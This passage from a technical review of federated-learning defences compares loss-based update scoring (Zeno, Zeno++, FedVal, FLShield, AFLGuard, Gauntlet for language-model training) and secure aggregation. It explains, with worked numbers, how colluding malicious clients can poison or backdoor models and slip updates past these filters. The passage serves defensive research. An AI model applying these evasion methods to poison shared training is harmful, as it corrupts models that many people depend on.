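Shrestha and Joshi tested the rule on MNIST with 50 clients, ten of which took part in each of 100 rounds. In the attack runs, ten of the 50 clients were malicious and trained on shifted labels, with a 2 labelled as a 3, for example. The comparison included plain averaging and a method that accepts every update but weights it by a trust score. That score combines the client's z, its past scores, the direction and length of its update, and how often it has taken part recently. The full method uses both the cut-off and these weights, and combines the accepted updates with a trimmed mean. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs.

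| Measure | No attack, moderate skew | Attack, moderate skew | Attack, severe skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest updates accepted | 89.9 | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| Malicious updates accepted | none sent | 4.2 | 11.5 |
| Accuracy with the cut-off | 98.5 | 98.4 | 95.3 |
| Accuracy with trust weights only | 98.5 | 98.4 | 96.4 |
| Accuracy with plain averaging | 98.6 | 72.8 | 79.6 |

When the clients' data were very different, the server rejected nearly a quarter of the honest updates, and accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with trust weights alone. Although the cut-off did not improve accuracy in these tests, Shrestha and Joshi value it because an operator who pays clients for their contributions has to decide which updates to accept, even if a low weight would already make a bad update harmless.

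The experiment does not test the main claim, because no run used a threshold of zero. The server also rejected 10% of honest updates when there was no attack, although a normal distribution would put only about one value in 4,300 below −3.5. The accuracy changes may have had long tails, ten clients may have been too few for a stable MAD, or the direction check may have caused most of the rejections. Shrestha and Joshi do not report the two checks separately and did not vary either threshold.

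Random client selection can also make the median unreliable, which happens when at least five of the ten selected clients are malicious. If 10 of 50 clients are malicious, this will occur in about 1.8% of rounds, or roughly two rounds in a run of 100.

### Weights in place of a hard limit

An operator can reduce the effect of a bad score instead of moving the cut-off. In *Federated Behavioural Planes*, Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues (2024) compress each client model's errors on the individual server samples into a point on a two-dimensional plane. A model with no errors lies at the centre and scores highest, and the score falls steadily to zero at a distance of 1. They multiply this by a score for how closely the model's decision boundaries match those of the other clients, and use the result as the client's weight. An honest client may deviate in some rounds and still contribute over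 time, so they also take a moving average of each client's behaviour. One bad round then reduces the client's influence without excluding it.

This requires the server to recognise clients from one round to the next, which Zeno++ does not require. It also makes the threshold less visible, since the threshold is now the distance of 1 on the plane at which a client loses all influence.

### Scoring each class separately

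Valadi and colleagues' FedVal combines peer-relative scores with soft weights for each class of the validation data. For each class, the server measures how far the client's loss is below the round's average, in units of the mean absolute deviation. It multiplies this by 3, adds a baseline of 9, and sums the results over the classes. A similar term covers the overall loss. Each client's weight in the average is its share of the clients' combined score. An average client gets 9 points per class, and a client whose loss is three deviations above average on every class gets no points for any class.

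The server also gives more weight to classes on which the clients do poorly. If the clients' average loss on a class is above their average loss on all classes, the server multiplies the deviation for that class by the ratio of the first average to the second, raised to a power s₂. The power starts at 3, and in each round the server tries five values and keeps the one that gives the lowest validation loss. The only client with sevens can then get a large weight, even if its model is worse than the others on most other digits.

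On FEMNIST, where lowercase letters are rare, this raised accuracy on them from 32% with plain averaging to 53%, with similar accuracy on the common classes. On CIFAR-10, one validation image per class was enough to defend against an attack on overall accuracy, and 75 images in total were enough to defend against clients that taught the model to label horses as deer. FedVal also converged with 80% of the clients malicious, whereas LFR had failed at 40%.

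The 80% result is surprising given the formula. Suppose all malicious clients have one loss on a class and all honest clients have a lower one. If a share p of the clients is malicious, each malicious client's loss lies 1/(2p) mean absolute deviations above the average, which is 5 when p is 10%, 2.5 when p is 20% and 0.6 when p is 80%. The malicious clients therefore lose all weight only if they make up less than a sixth of the round. At 80%, each would score 7.1 points per class against 16.5 for an honest client, and together they would hold 63% of the weight. The multiplier for neglected classes can prevent this, since a value near 5 would reduce the malicious scores to zero. The adaptive choice of s₂ may therefore account for most of the protection, but Valadi and colleagues did not test FedVal without it.

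Using averages instead of medians creates another weakness. Suppose eight honest clients have a loss of 0.5, one malicious client has 2.5 and another has 100. The loss of 100 raises the mean absolute deviation to about 17.9, so the client with a loss of 2.5 keeps 97% of an honest client's weight. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that colluding clients could shift the mean, but consider this mostly irrelevant for classification, where they regard losses as limited. But cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the server would have to cap it.

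### Judging an update by its worst class

*FLShield* measures a candidate model's loss impact per class, which is the fall in average loss on each class from the previous model to the candidate. The server takes the lowest of these values, rather than their sum, as the candidate's score, then ranks the candidates and keeps the top half. The validation data belong to clients, so the server needs none of its own, and it checks the clients' reports for outliers.

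Ranking candidates by their worst class is a sensible choice against attacks on one class, which barely affect the average. In a CIFAR-10 test where 40% of the clients were malicious and relabelled one class as another, the model recognised 83.6% of the attacked class with this ranking and 73.0% when the server ranked candidates by the mean over classes. Replacing loss with accuracy did far more damage, cutting recognition of the attacked class from 88.7% to 25.3% in a separate comparison. The server accepted 26% of the malicious candidates under accuracy and none under loss.

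Class scores also made the results depend less on which clients validated. In one test, half of each client's examples came from a single class. Reports from clients with different main classes differed only slightly more than reports from clients with the same main class (average distances of 0.0128 and 0.0126). When each client instead reported one overall loss impact per candidate, the reports clustered by main class.

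Keeping the top half is still a fixed cutoff. In the CIFAR-10 test, the server caught every malicious update but also rejected 13% of the honest ones. The rule itself causes most of that loss, because when 60% of the candidates are honest, keeping only half discards about a sixth of the honest ones even if every score is right.

Ranking by the worst class also penalises the unusual clients that class scores are supposed to protect. Suppose an honest client has no sevens in its data. Its update lowers the loss by 0.3 on each of the other nine digits and raises it by 0.8 on sevens, so the average loss falls by 0.19, but its score is −0.8. A malicious update that raises the loss on one class by 0.6 would rank higher. FLShield reduces this problem by never scoring a client's model alone. In the version that gives each client its own candidate, 25% of the candidate comes from that client's update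 and the rest from similar updates by other clients. The defence failed when the server tested the individual models instead.

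## What harm can attackers still do under loss-based scoring?

If b is at least q, Zeno keeps only updates that score at least as well as some honest update on that round's scoring batch, no matter how many clients are malicious. Zeno++ instead caps each accepted update's estimated harm to the server's loss at γε. Both limits apply to one step at a time and only to harm that the server's data can measure, so attackers can still do several kinds of harm.

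### Updates that do nothing

In the earlier example with five updates, a near-zero update entered the average only because b was too small. When honest updates are noisy, a near-zero update can enter even if b equals q. For example, the loss ½‖x‖² has true gradient (1, 0) at the point (1, 0). Two honest clients send (1, 10) and two send (1, −10), so sampling noise dominates the second parameter. Three malicious clients send zeros. With γ = 0.1, each honest update applied alone raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.905, while a zero leaves it at 0.5, so the three zeros rank first. With b = 3, the server averages the three zeros and one honest update, which raises the loss to 0.507. Averaging only the four honest updates would give exactly (1, 0) and lower the loss to 0.405.

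Scoring updates one at a time misses how averaging cancels their noise. Zeno's convergence theorem does not exclude this outcome, because its sampling-noise term is 25γ here, fifty times the progress term. The noise variance in the example is 100 times the squared length of the gradient, which is extreme but only about twice what the cosines in the Zeno++ runs suggest.

Molodtsov and colleagues recognise that honest gradients can raise the loss, but BANT skips any update that raises it. In this example, BANT would therefore not move the model. Larger client batches are a better remedy. With batches six times as large, the noise would fall from 10 to about 4, each honest update would lower the loss by itself, and the zero updates would rank last.

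### Taking most of the places

When 12 of 20 clients are malicious and b = 12, the server averages eight updates, and all eight can be malicious if they score above the honest ones. Colluding clients can do this by pooling their data, which makes their shared update less noisy than any single honest one.

Suppose the validation data contain no information about the second of two parameters. The true loss is ½‖x‖², the model starts at (2, 0), and honest clients send the true gradient, (2, 0). The malicious clients send (2.2, 3). With γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0005, the honest updates score 0.378 and the malicious ones 0.409, so the server selects only malicious updates. The true loss still falls in that round, from 2 to 1.63, almost as far as with honest updates. If the malicious clients repeat this for five rounds, each time sending 1.1 times the honest value for the first parameter and 3 for the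 second, the true loss ends at 1.75, compared with 0.70 under honest training. Meanwhile, the loss on the server's validation data falls slightly faster than it would with honest updates.

A minority can do the same if b is set too high. With 4 malicious clients out of 20, they can make up at most a quarter of the average when b = 4, but all of it when b = 16. A large b protects against updates that score badly, but it concentrates the average on the best-scoring clients, which may be malicious.

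### Small harms that add up

Zeno++ uses a first-order score, which ignores curvature, so an update can pass even if it slightly raises the loss. Take the loss ½‖x‖² again, with the image settings from the Zeno++ experiments and an exact server gradient v. An update whose cosine with v is 0.02 always passes. Each such step multiplies the loss by 1.006, so 500 of them multiply it by 20. The server rescales every update to the length of v, which grows with the loss, so the steps get longer as the model gets worse.

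Honest updates lower the loss. If their cosine with v is 0.14, as the noise estimate suggests, each one multiplies the loss by 0.982. The loss therefore grows without limit only if about three quarters of the accepted updates are malicious. Zeno++ does not prevent this, since a few fast clients can send most of the updates.

The best-known attack of this gradual kind is "A Little Is Enough", in which colluding clients shift each parameter by a small amount within the normal spread of honest updates. Its strength depends heavily on the task. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, it cut the average accuracy across defences from 95.1% to 57.6% on MNIST, but only from 71.2% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the weak result on CIFAR-10 to the attack's formula for the size of the shift, which gave values that were too small. Zeno still failed against an attack of this type on CIFAR-10 in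 experiments by Allen-Zhu and colleagues.

### Harm outside the validation data

A backdoor makes a model give the attacker's chosen label to any input that contains a hidden trigger. If none of the server's 100 validation images contains the trigger, a model that mislabels every triggered image can have the same validation loss as a clean one.

In systems where clients supply the validation data, malicious clients can also falsify the scores. *SLVR* (2025) considers an attacker who controls both the updates and the validation data of the corrupted clients, and proves that extreme manipulation is the attacker's best strategy. Suppose ten clients score each update from 0 to 1 and the server averages their scores. Three malicious validators give an honest update 0 and a malicious one 1. If the seven honest validators give the honest update 0.5 and the malicious one 0.1, the averages are 0.35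 and 0.37, so the malicious update ranks higher.

### Zeno++ against AFLGuard

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AFLGuard*, compared Zeno++ with a rule of their own for asynchronous training. AFLGuard also computes a gradient v on the server's clean data, but it accepts an update g only if the distance between the two is small enough:

‖g − v‖ ≤ λ‖v‖

The server then applies the update without rescaling it. λ was 1.5 or 1.8, depending on the dataset. With these values, AFLGuard limits an update's length strictly but its direction only loosely. It rejects any update more than 2.5 or 2.8 times as long as v, but accepts an update of the same length as v if its cosine with v is above −0.125 or −0.62. Fang, Liu and colleagues ran a simplified Zeno++ that accepts any update with a positive cosine.

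The distance rule can also accept bad updates. It accepts a zero update whenever λ is at least 1, and an exactly reversed copy of v if the copy is at most 0.5 or 0.8 times as long as v. Zeno++ would usually reject the reversed copy.

In the main tests, 20% of the clients were malicious, and the data differed moderately from client to client. The server held 100 clean examples, half of them from a single class. The attacks included sending the gradient multiplied by −10 and an adaptive attack that Fang, Liu and colleagues designed against AFLGuard. The table gives test error rates. HAR is a dataset of human activities recorded by smartphones, and the histology images show colorectal tissue.

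| Dataset | Zeno++, no attack | Zeno++, −10 × gradient | Zeno++, adaptive | AFLGuard, no attack | AFLGuard, −10 × gradient | AFLGuard, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| HAR | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Histology | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

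Undefended asynchronous training had an error rate of at least 0.83 under both attacks on every dataset, so Zeno++ gave substantial protection on the easier tasks. It gave little against the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10. Even with no attack, its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.41, compared with 0.26 for undefended training, which suggests that false rejections are a large part of the problem.

The skewed validation data probably caused many of them. On MNIST, Fang, Liu and colleagues varied the share of the server's examples that came from one class:

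| Share from one class | Zeno++, no attack | Zeno++, adaptive | AFLGuard, no attack | AFLGuard, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

With balanced data, the two methods performed almost equally. At 80%, Zeno++ failed even with no attackers, while AFLGuard hardly changed. If v points towards one class, many honest updates have a negative cosine with it, and AFLGuard's looser limit on direction accepts more of them.

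An old server gradient also hurt Zeno++ more than AFLGuard. On MNIST, Zeno++ resisted the adaptive attack only while the gradient was at most 80 steps old, whereas AFLGuard worked with delays of up to 200 steps. On a synthetic linear-regression task that met all of AFLGuard's theoretical assumptions, both methods had a prediction error of 0.03 under every attack.

The comparison favours AFLGuard in one respect, because Fang, Liu and colleagues tuned λ on a separate set of 200 examples drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data. An operator with only a skewed sample would not have such a set. The adaptive attack, however, targeted AFLGuard, so the 0.82 for Zeno++ comes from an attack that was not designed for it. An attack tailored to Zeno++ could do more damage on the tasks where it held up.

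### Tests with matching clean data

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SecureAFL* that Zeno++, AFLGuard and the loss-weighted Sageflow need a clean dataset that closely matches the clients' data, which a server often cannot get. Their method uses no clean data. It rejects a client's update if the gradient has changed unusually fast since that client's last one. It then estimates from past updates what all the other clients would have sent, and takes the coordinate-wise median. This brings back the requirement that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. The method also lets the server infer more about each client's data, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge as a privacy concern.

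Their experiments nevertheless gave the other methods matching data, 100 clean examples drawn uniformly from the clients' own datasets. Again, 20% of the clients were malicious. The table gives the test error without an attack, then the highest test error under any of five attacks on overall accuracy: label flipping, sign flipping, random noise, an adaptive attack on SecureAFL, and Min-Max. In Min-Max, the attacker places the malicious update as far from the honest average as possible while keeping its distance from every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest updates.

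| Dataset | Zeno++ | Sageflow | SecureAFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.17, 0.33 | 0.14, 0.90 | 0.12, 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23, 0.34 | 0.28, 0.85 | 0.23, 0.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.48, 0.83 | 0.56, 0.94 | 0.43, 0.56 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.62, 0.67 | 0.63, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.66 |

On CIFAR-10, Zeno++ was as good as SecureAFL. Without an attack, Zeno++ had an error of 0.23, compared with 0.41 in the AFLGuard experiments, while AFLGuard's error was nearly the same in the two papers (0.25 and 0.26). The number of clients, the learning rate and the length of training also differed, but the results fit the view that Zeno++ performs badly with skewed validation data and reasonably well with a matching sample.

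On CIFAR-100, the adaptive attack raised Zeno++'s error to 0.83. The server had about one example for each of the 100 classes, so v was probably very noisy. Backdoor attacks succeeded on 37% to 54% of the targeted CIFAR-10 images under Zeno++, compared with at most 10% under SecureAFL.

The worst failure was on Udacity, a driving dataset where the model predicts a steering angle. With two of ten clients malicious, training with Zeno++ diverged under three of the four attacks, and only the random noise attack left a usable model. Gao and colleagues do not explain the divergence, but one possible cause is the growth in step length described above. If the model trains on squared error, the gradient grows in proportion to the error, so a model whose error starts to rise gets a longer v and takes longer steps. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss used for classification does not grow in this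 way.

Sageflow did about as badly as undefended training under noise on CIFAR-10 (0.83 against 0.80). This may be because the setting was asynchronous. Sageflow computes each model's loss weight as a share of a total, so if the server applies one update at a time, the weight is always 1 and the loss has no effect. The result is therefore weak evidence about loss weighting in synchronous rounds.

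Gao and colleagues also tested more uneven client data on Fashion-MNIST. As each class became concentrated in fewer clients, the error under Zeno++ and AFLGuard rose sharply, even with simple attacks. They attribute this to a growing mismatch between the server's data and the clients' data. But the server's examples still came from the clients' combined data, so they matched the overall mix and differed only from each individual client's data. A larger or better sample would not remove that difference.

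All of these comparisons come from researchers who were proposing competing methods. Minghong Fang, who proposed ERR and LFR with colleagues in 2019, also co-wrote the AFLGuard and SecureAFL papers.

### What broader attack studies cover

Few of the recent attack studies test a defence that scores updates by loss. The most similar defence in the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues is FLTrust. Averaged over eight attacks that alter the updates directly, FLTrust had the highest accuracy of the 17 defences on both datasets, with 92.0% on MNIST and 72.0% on CIFAR-10. Plain averaging reached 62.4% and 57.2%. The gap was widest on MNIST with non-identical client data and one gradient per round (88.3% against 47.0%). Zhang and colleagues attribute FLTrust's strength partly to training the server model on data with the same distribution as the clients' data, a condition Gao and colleagues consider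 unrealistic.

In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) study attackers who never communicate with each other. Each compromised client shifts its own honest update in a harmful direction and limits the size of the shift based on how much the global model has recently changed between rounds. With 20% of clients malicious, the attack cut accuracy on MNIST by 12 to 81 percentage points under eight defences that compare updates with one another. Under FLTrust, the drop was about 7 points. Mouri and colleagues tested no loss-scored defence. They object that storing a trusted dataset on the server violates a basic principle of federated learning.

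*A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that optimises malicious updates to stay just inside a defence's filter. The attack broke FLAME, MDAM, FLDetector and Centered Clipping, none of which uses validation data, but the paper does not test it against a loss-scored method. The attacker must be able to work out which updates the filter will accept. Against Zeno, that would mean predicting the score on a batch that the server has not yet drawn. A malicious client whose data resembles the server's could still estimate this score, especially if the server uses many samples, because a larger batch gives a more predictable score.

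Neither these studies nor those by Fang, Liu and Gao include an attack designed specifically to defeat Zeno's descent score or the Zeno++ test. The good results for Zeno++ on the easier datasets are therefore weak evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who had studied it.

### How much do the attacks cost?

A defender can reply that some of these harms are mild and others take work to cause. To outrank honest clients, an attacker has to send updates that lower the loss on samples it has not seen, which requires suitable data and actual training. In the example with the hidden parameter, the malicious clients were faster than honest clients would have been at improving the part of the model that the server could measure. The attacker effectively does some of the training in return for the chance to do harm elsewhere.

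Attackers can send zero updates without doing any work, but these mostly slow training, and an operator can respond with larger client batches or more rounds. Slower training can still be a serious harm because a run has a limited budget. In the Udacity result, by contrast, the model was diverging, and extra rounds would not have fixed it.

Controlling enough clients is also hard. Mouri and colleagues note that successful attacks usually need about 20% of the clients, or 200,000 devices in a system with a million participants. Colluding attackers must also keep those devices in contact, and firewalls may detect the traffic. If the clients are hospitals or banks, the attacker would have to break into several well-guarded networks. Fake clients are easier to create, but the server may detect them when it verifies who is taking part.

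These obstacles protect some deployments better than others. The XFED attack doesn't require devices to communicate with each other, so self-spreading malware could carry it out. In asynchronous training, an attacker may not need many devices, because Zeno++ doesn't limit how often one client can send updates.

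## Can loss-based scoring work at large scale or when updates are hidden?

Gauntlet is a system for scoring and paying clients in an open network, where anyone can register without approval or identification. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, used it to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own currency, paid clients according to the measured value of their updates.

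The clients all trained on FineWebEdu, a public collection of web text, and put their updates in cloud storage that everyone could read. This makes loss-based scoring much easier than in federated learning, where clients keep their data private. The scoring text comes from the same collection as the training text, and it needs no separate labels because a language model learns to predict the next piece of text.

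### A smaller trial step

A validator does the scoring that a server does in Zeno. It tests a client's update Δ on a random batch of text D:

Score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ is the current parameters and L is the loss. This is Zeno's score without the size penalty. The trial step β is smaller than the learning rate α of the real step. A single update is noisier than an average of many, so a full-length trial step can raise the loss even if the update is useful. Lidin and colleagues found that large trial steps produced more negative scores and less consistent rankings.

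A smaller trial step also helps against updates of zero. In the earlier example where these ranked first, an honest update with a trial step of 0.1 raised the loss from 0.5 to 0.905. With a trial step of 0.01, each honest update lowers the loss to 0.495 and ranks above the zero updates. Any trial step below about 0.02 would work, and the server could still use a step of 0.1 for the averaged update.

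Unlike this formula, the paper's pseudocode applies only the signs of the update's entries, at the full learning rate α, so every parameter moves by the same amount. An enormous update would usually get a very bad score under the formula, but the pseudocode ignores the update's length when scoring, so the validator has to control length in some other way.

### From scores to ratings

The validator scored only five randomly chosen clients per round. Learn Bittensor's introductory page *τemplar* reports that about 200 GPUs took part and a round lasted 84 seconds. If each GPU was a separate client, the validator scored a given client about once every 40 rounds, or 56 minutes.

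Raw scores from different rounds are hard to compare. Lidin and colleagues found that the same client, with the same strategy, could get very different scores in consecutive rounds. Within a round, however, the ranking was a good guide to quality, and clients that processed more data scored better. It makes sense that rankings within a round are more reliable, because the validator tests all five updates on the same model.

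The validator therefore keeps only the clients' ranking in each round. It treats the round as a match between five players and updates their ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. Suppose client A lowers the loss by 0.010 in one round and client B lowers it by 0.006 forty rounds later. B's smaller gain may only mean that the model has improved and further gains are harder. If A usually ranks above its opponents and B usually ranks below similar ones, the ratings will show that A is better, even if the two are never in the same round.

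Ratings react slowly, though, and clients can exploit this. According to Learn Bittensor, some clients did good work at first, then switched off their machines and relied on their earlier ratings. With 200 clients, a top-rated client that turned malicious would have about a 50% chance of going 27 rounds without a new score.

Checks that need less computation cover part of this gap. The validator runs them on more clients in each round, always including those whose updates it currently uses. It looks for missing, late or wrongly formatted updates. Each client also sends two parameter values from every tensor (block of parameters) in its copy of the model. Every real step moves each parameter by exactly α, so the average difference from the validator's copy, divided by α, roughly shows how many steps the client is out of date, and the limit is three. Each failure multiplies part of the client's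 score by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce that part to about 24% of its original value. These checks would catch a client that had switched off its machine, but they would miss one that sends a well-formed, harmful update on time.

### Catching copied updates

Because updates are public, a client can download another's update and submit it as its own. The copy lowers the loss as much as the original, so the loss score can't detect it.

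Gauntlet penalizes copied updates by assigning each client its own portion of text in every round. The validator measures how much the client's update lowers the loss on that text and on random text, then records +1 if the loss falls more on the assigned text and −1 if it falls less. It multiplies the client's rating by a running average of these results. An honest client has trained on its assigned text, so it should usually get +1. If it does so 80% of the time, its average is 0.6. A copier submits an update trained on another client's text, so it gets +1 about half the time and its average is close to zero. Someone who registers twice and sends the same update from both accounts has a similar problem.

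Because the test uses only the sign of the difference, a client might be able to copy most of an update and add just enough training on its own assigned text to get +1 most of the time. Lidin and colleagues do not report testing this.

The payment rule also discourages splitting one machine's work among several accounts. The validator subtracts the lowest client's score from each score and squares the result before dividing up the reward. A client 2 points above the lowest gets four times as much as a client 1 point above, so two accounts at 1 point together earn half as much as one account at 2. This only deters people who want the money, so it won't stop an attacker who wants to damage the model.

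### Fifteen places in the average

In each round, the 15 clients with the highest final scores contributed equally to the update. If there were about 200 clients, this is like running Zeno with b = 185. A single bad client is rarely selected, but eight colluding clients with excellent ratings would hold a majority of the 15 places.

Before averaging, each client's machine rescales the 15 updates to the same length. After averaging, it keeps only the sign of each entry, so every parameter moves by α. Taking signs limits the size of the step, but without rescaling, one client could still choose its direction. If 14 clients sent 1 for some parameter and one sent −1,000, the average would be negative and the parameter would move the wrong way. Rescaling limits each client to a fifteenth of the total length, though a client could still concentrate its share on a few entries and decide their signs.

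Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a single update with a huge magnitude could disrupt training before the client's rating fell. Learn Bittensor reports that on a Christmas Day, someone disrupted the whole network by sending updates with very large values, and the developers spent 48 hours fixing it. The page gives no further details, but the account suggests that loss scoring and ratings alone did not stop the attack. The page also puts the tolerance for mistakes in this kind of training at only 5% to 7.5%, without saying how anyone measured it. One place in 15 is 6.7%, which is within that range.

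### What the 1.2-billion-parameter run showed

Lidin and colleagues compared the model with one that used AdamW, a standard training method, on 15 machines with a fixed amount of text each, and with published results for DeMo, the compression method that Gauntlet's clients used. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and basic science:

| Model | Training tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
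|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet run | 100–200 billion (estimate) | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| AdamW | 120 billion | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |
| DeMo | 100 billion | 48.0 | 70.0 | 55.0 |

The Gauntlet run matched AdamW for the same number of rounds, and its loss fell faster during the first half. The clients may have achieved this by processing more text, since Gauntlet paid for better updates and nobody controlled how much data went into them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that open training is as efficient per token (a word or part of a word).

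In a separate simulation with three clients, one processed 400,000 tokens per round, another processed 800,000, and the third fell three rounds behind and kept using its outdated model. The loss scores varied widely from step to step, but the order of the clients stayed fairly consistent, and the ratings soon separated them. The client with twice the data was rated well ahead, while the outdated client's rating lagged. This supports using ratings to measure effort and catch faults, but none of the clients was trying to do harm.

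An earlier version of Gauntlet let the clients' and validator's copies of the model diverge. Lidin and colleagues found that they then couldn't tell whether a poor score came from the update or from differences between the copies, so Gauntlet now requires every client to keep the same model. Asynchronous training, which Zeno++ allows and Gauntlet avoids, causes a similar problem because a poor score can come from a bad update or an outdated one.

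### Covenant-72B

The same team, by then called Covenant AI, next used Gauntlet for a model 60 times larger. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each client needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre GPUs. A client took 30 training steps on its own before sending a heavily compressed update, and a round lasted about 21 minutes.

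The validator again scored a subset of clients on small batches, kept OpenSkill ratings, and compared results on assigned text with results on random text. The rescaling now used the median length of the updates, so that an unusually long update could not dominate. The average included updates from at most 20 clients.

The next table compares the model with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre, with K2, a 65-billion-parameter model also trained in a data centre, and with INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet by approved participants. The scores are accuracy in per cent:

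| Test | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B | K2 | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens (trillions) | 1.1 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 44.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 79.6 | 76.0 | 71.8 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.6 | 82.5 | 77.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 49.4 | 48.0 | 43.8 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 63.3 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 32.7 |

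Covenant-72B beat LLaMA-2-70B on two of the seven tests and K2 on three, and was trained on fewer tokens than either. The models differ in data and training recipe, so the table shows only that open training can reach roughly this level. Clark (2026) describes Covenant-72B in *ImportAI 449* as a standard language model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

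### Do these runs show robustness?

They show that a validator can score updates to models with billions of parameters, and that training with such scores can work when strangers supply the computing power. These models are far larger than the image classifiers in the Zeno experiments.

The two reports are much weaker evidence about attacks. Neither includes a controlled attack on a live run or a comparison run without scoring. Nobody knows how many clients were malicious, so we can't calculate how many malicious updates got through. In the Covenant-72B run, an average of 24.4 clients sent updates each round and 16.9 had theirs used, so about 31% of the updates went unused. Lidin and colleagues say that some of these failed checks or were of low quality, but they don't separate cheating from honest mistakes or from good updates that weren't selected, so the false-rejection rate is also unknown.

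Clients also had a reason to behave, because they were paid for useful work. In the larger run each client needed expensive hardware, so sabotage would have been expensive too, and perhaps no one tried it. The most common misbehaviour the accounts describe is trying to get paid for less work.

Participants do look for such openings. TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI’s TGIF* recounts that early participants behaved unpredictably, and that Sam Dare, Covenant AI's founder, concluded "Don't fight your miners", meaning that the system should make useful work pay best. Covenant AI later launched a contest called Crusades, and according to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap*, participants "broke it" within a day. Crusades is a different scheme from Gauntlet, so this is only weak evidence about the loss score, but participants will probably look for openings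 in any fixed scoring rule that pays money.

Controlled tests are possible at a moderate scale. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on the training of language models with up to 4 billion parameters. Each machine holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next machine. Trusted checkers compare these results with a running average of earlier ones, so the experiments do not test loss scoring. When a quarter of the machines at each stage sent zeros instead of results, the final loss of a 0.6-billion-parameter model rose from 3.82 to 11.76 without the checks, but was 3.81 with them. The checks missed machines that reversed the sign of their gradients, but these machines raised the loss only to 3.89. Similar experiments on Gauntlet, with clients that earn a high rating and then attack, would be much more informative than another successful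 run.

Gauntlet also needs an honest validator. Bittensor has several validators, and each must stake money it can lose for misconduct, but in the 1.2-billion-parameter run the validator with the largest stake chose the 15 clients. Control of the wider network is also disputed. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, alleging that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, still has authority over the network. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that Steeves denied one of the company's allegations, that he could suspend payments to projects.

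### When the server can't see the updates

Gauntlet's clients publish their updates, which hospitals or phone users could not safely do because an update can reveal information about the data used to compute it. Many federated systems therefore use secure aggregation, in which clients disguise their updates so that the server can recover only the sum.

Suppose three clients have the updates 2, 3 and −20. They agree on random masks that add up to zero, such as 7, −4 and −3, and send 9, −1 and −23. The server adds these and gets −15, the correct total. It cannot recover the individual updates, including the −20, so it cannot score them.

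The server could test the summed update and cancel the round if the loss rises, but then one malicious client could block every round. It could also apply secure aggregation within small groups and test each group's average. With 20 clients in five groups of four, four malicious clients in different groups would cause the server to reject four groups, which contain 12 of the 16 honest clients.

### How EIFFeL checks a hidden update

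In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2022), each client uses a method based on secret sharing to prove that its update satisfies a published rule, without revealing the update. To share the number 5 among three clients, the sender picks a random slope, say 3, and hands out the values of 5 + 3x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two shares reveal the 5, but one alone does not. If someone else shares the number 2 as 3, 4 and 5, each client can add its two shares to get 11, 15 and 19. These lie on the line 7 + 4x, so they reveal the sum, 7, but neither of the original numbers. The real scheme uses more complicated curves and arithmetic with remainders, so that small groups of colluding clients learn nothing.

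A round has four steps:

1. The server publishes the rule, and each client publishes an encryption key.
2. Each client splits its update into shares, along with a proof that the update satisfies the rule, and sends one encrypted share to every other client.
3. The clients check their shares of each proof and publish short summaries. The server combines the summaries and lists the clients whose proofs fail.
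4. Each remaining client adds up its shares of the accepted updates and sends the result. The server reconstructs the sum of the accepted updates.

Malicious clients can lie in steps 3 and 4, because the clients check one another. The server corrects false shares with an error-correcting code, which works only if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious (at most 32 of 100). Zeno++ made progress when 8 of 10 clients were malicious, so hiding the updates loses much of the tolerance for malicious clients that clean data provides.

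### Which rules does EIFFeL test?

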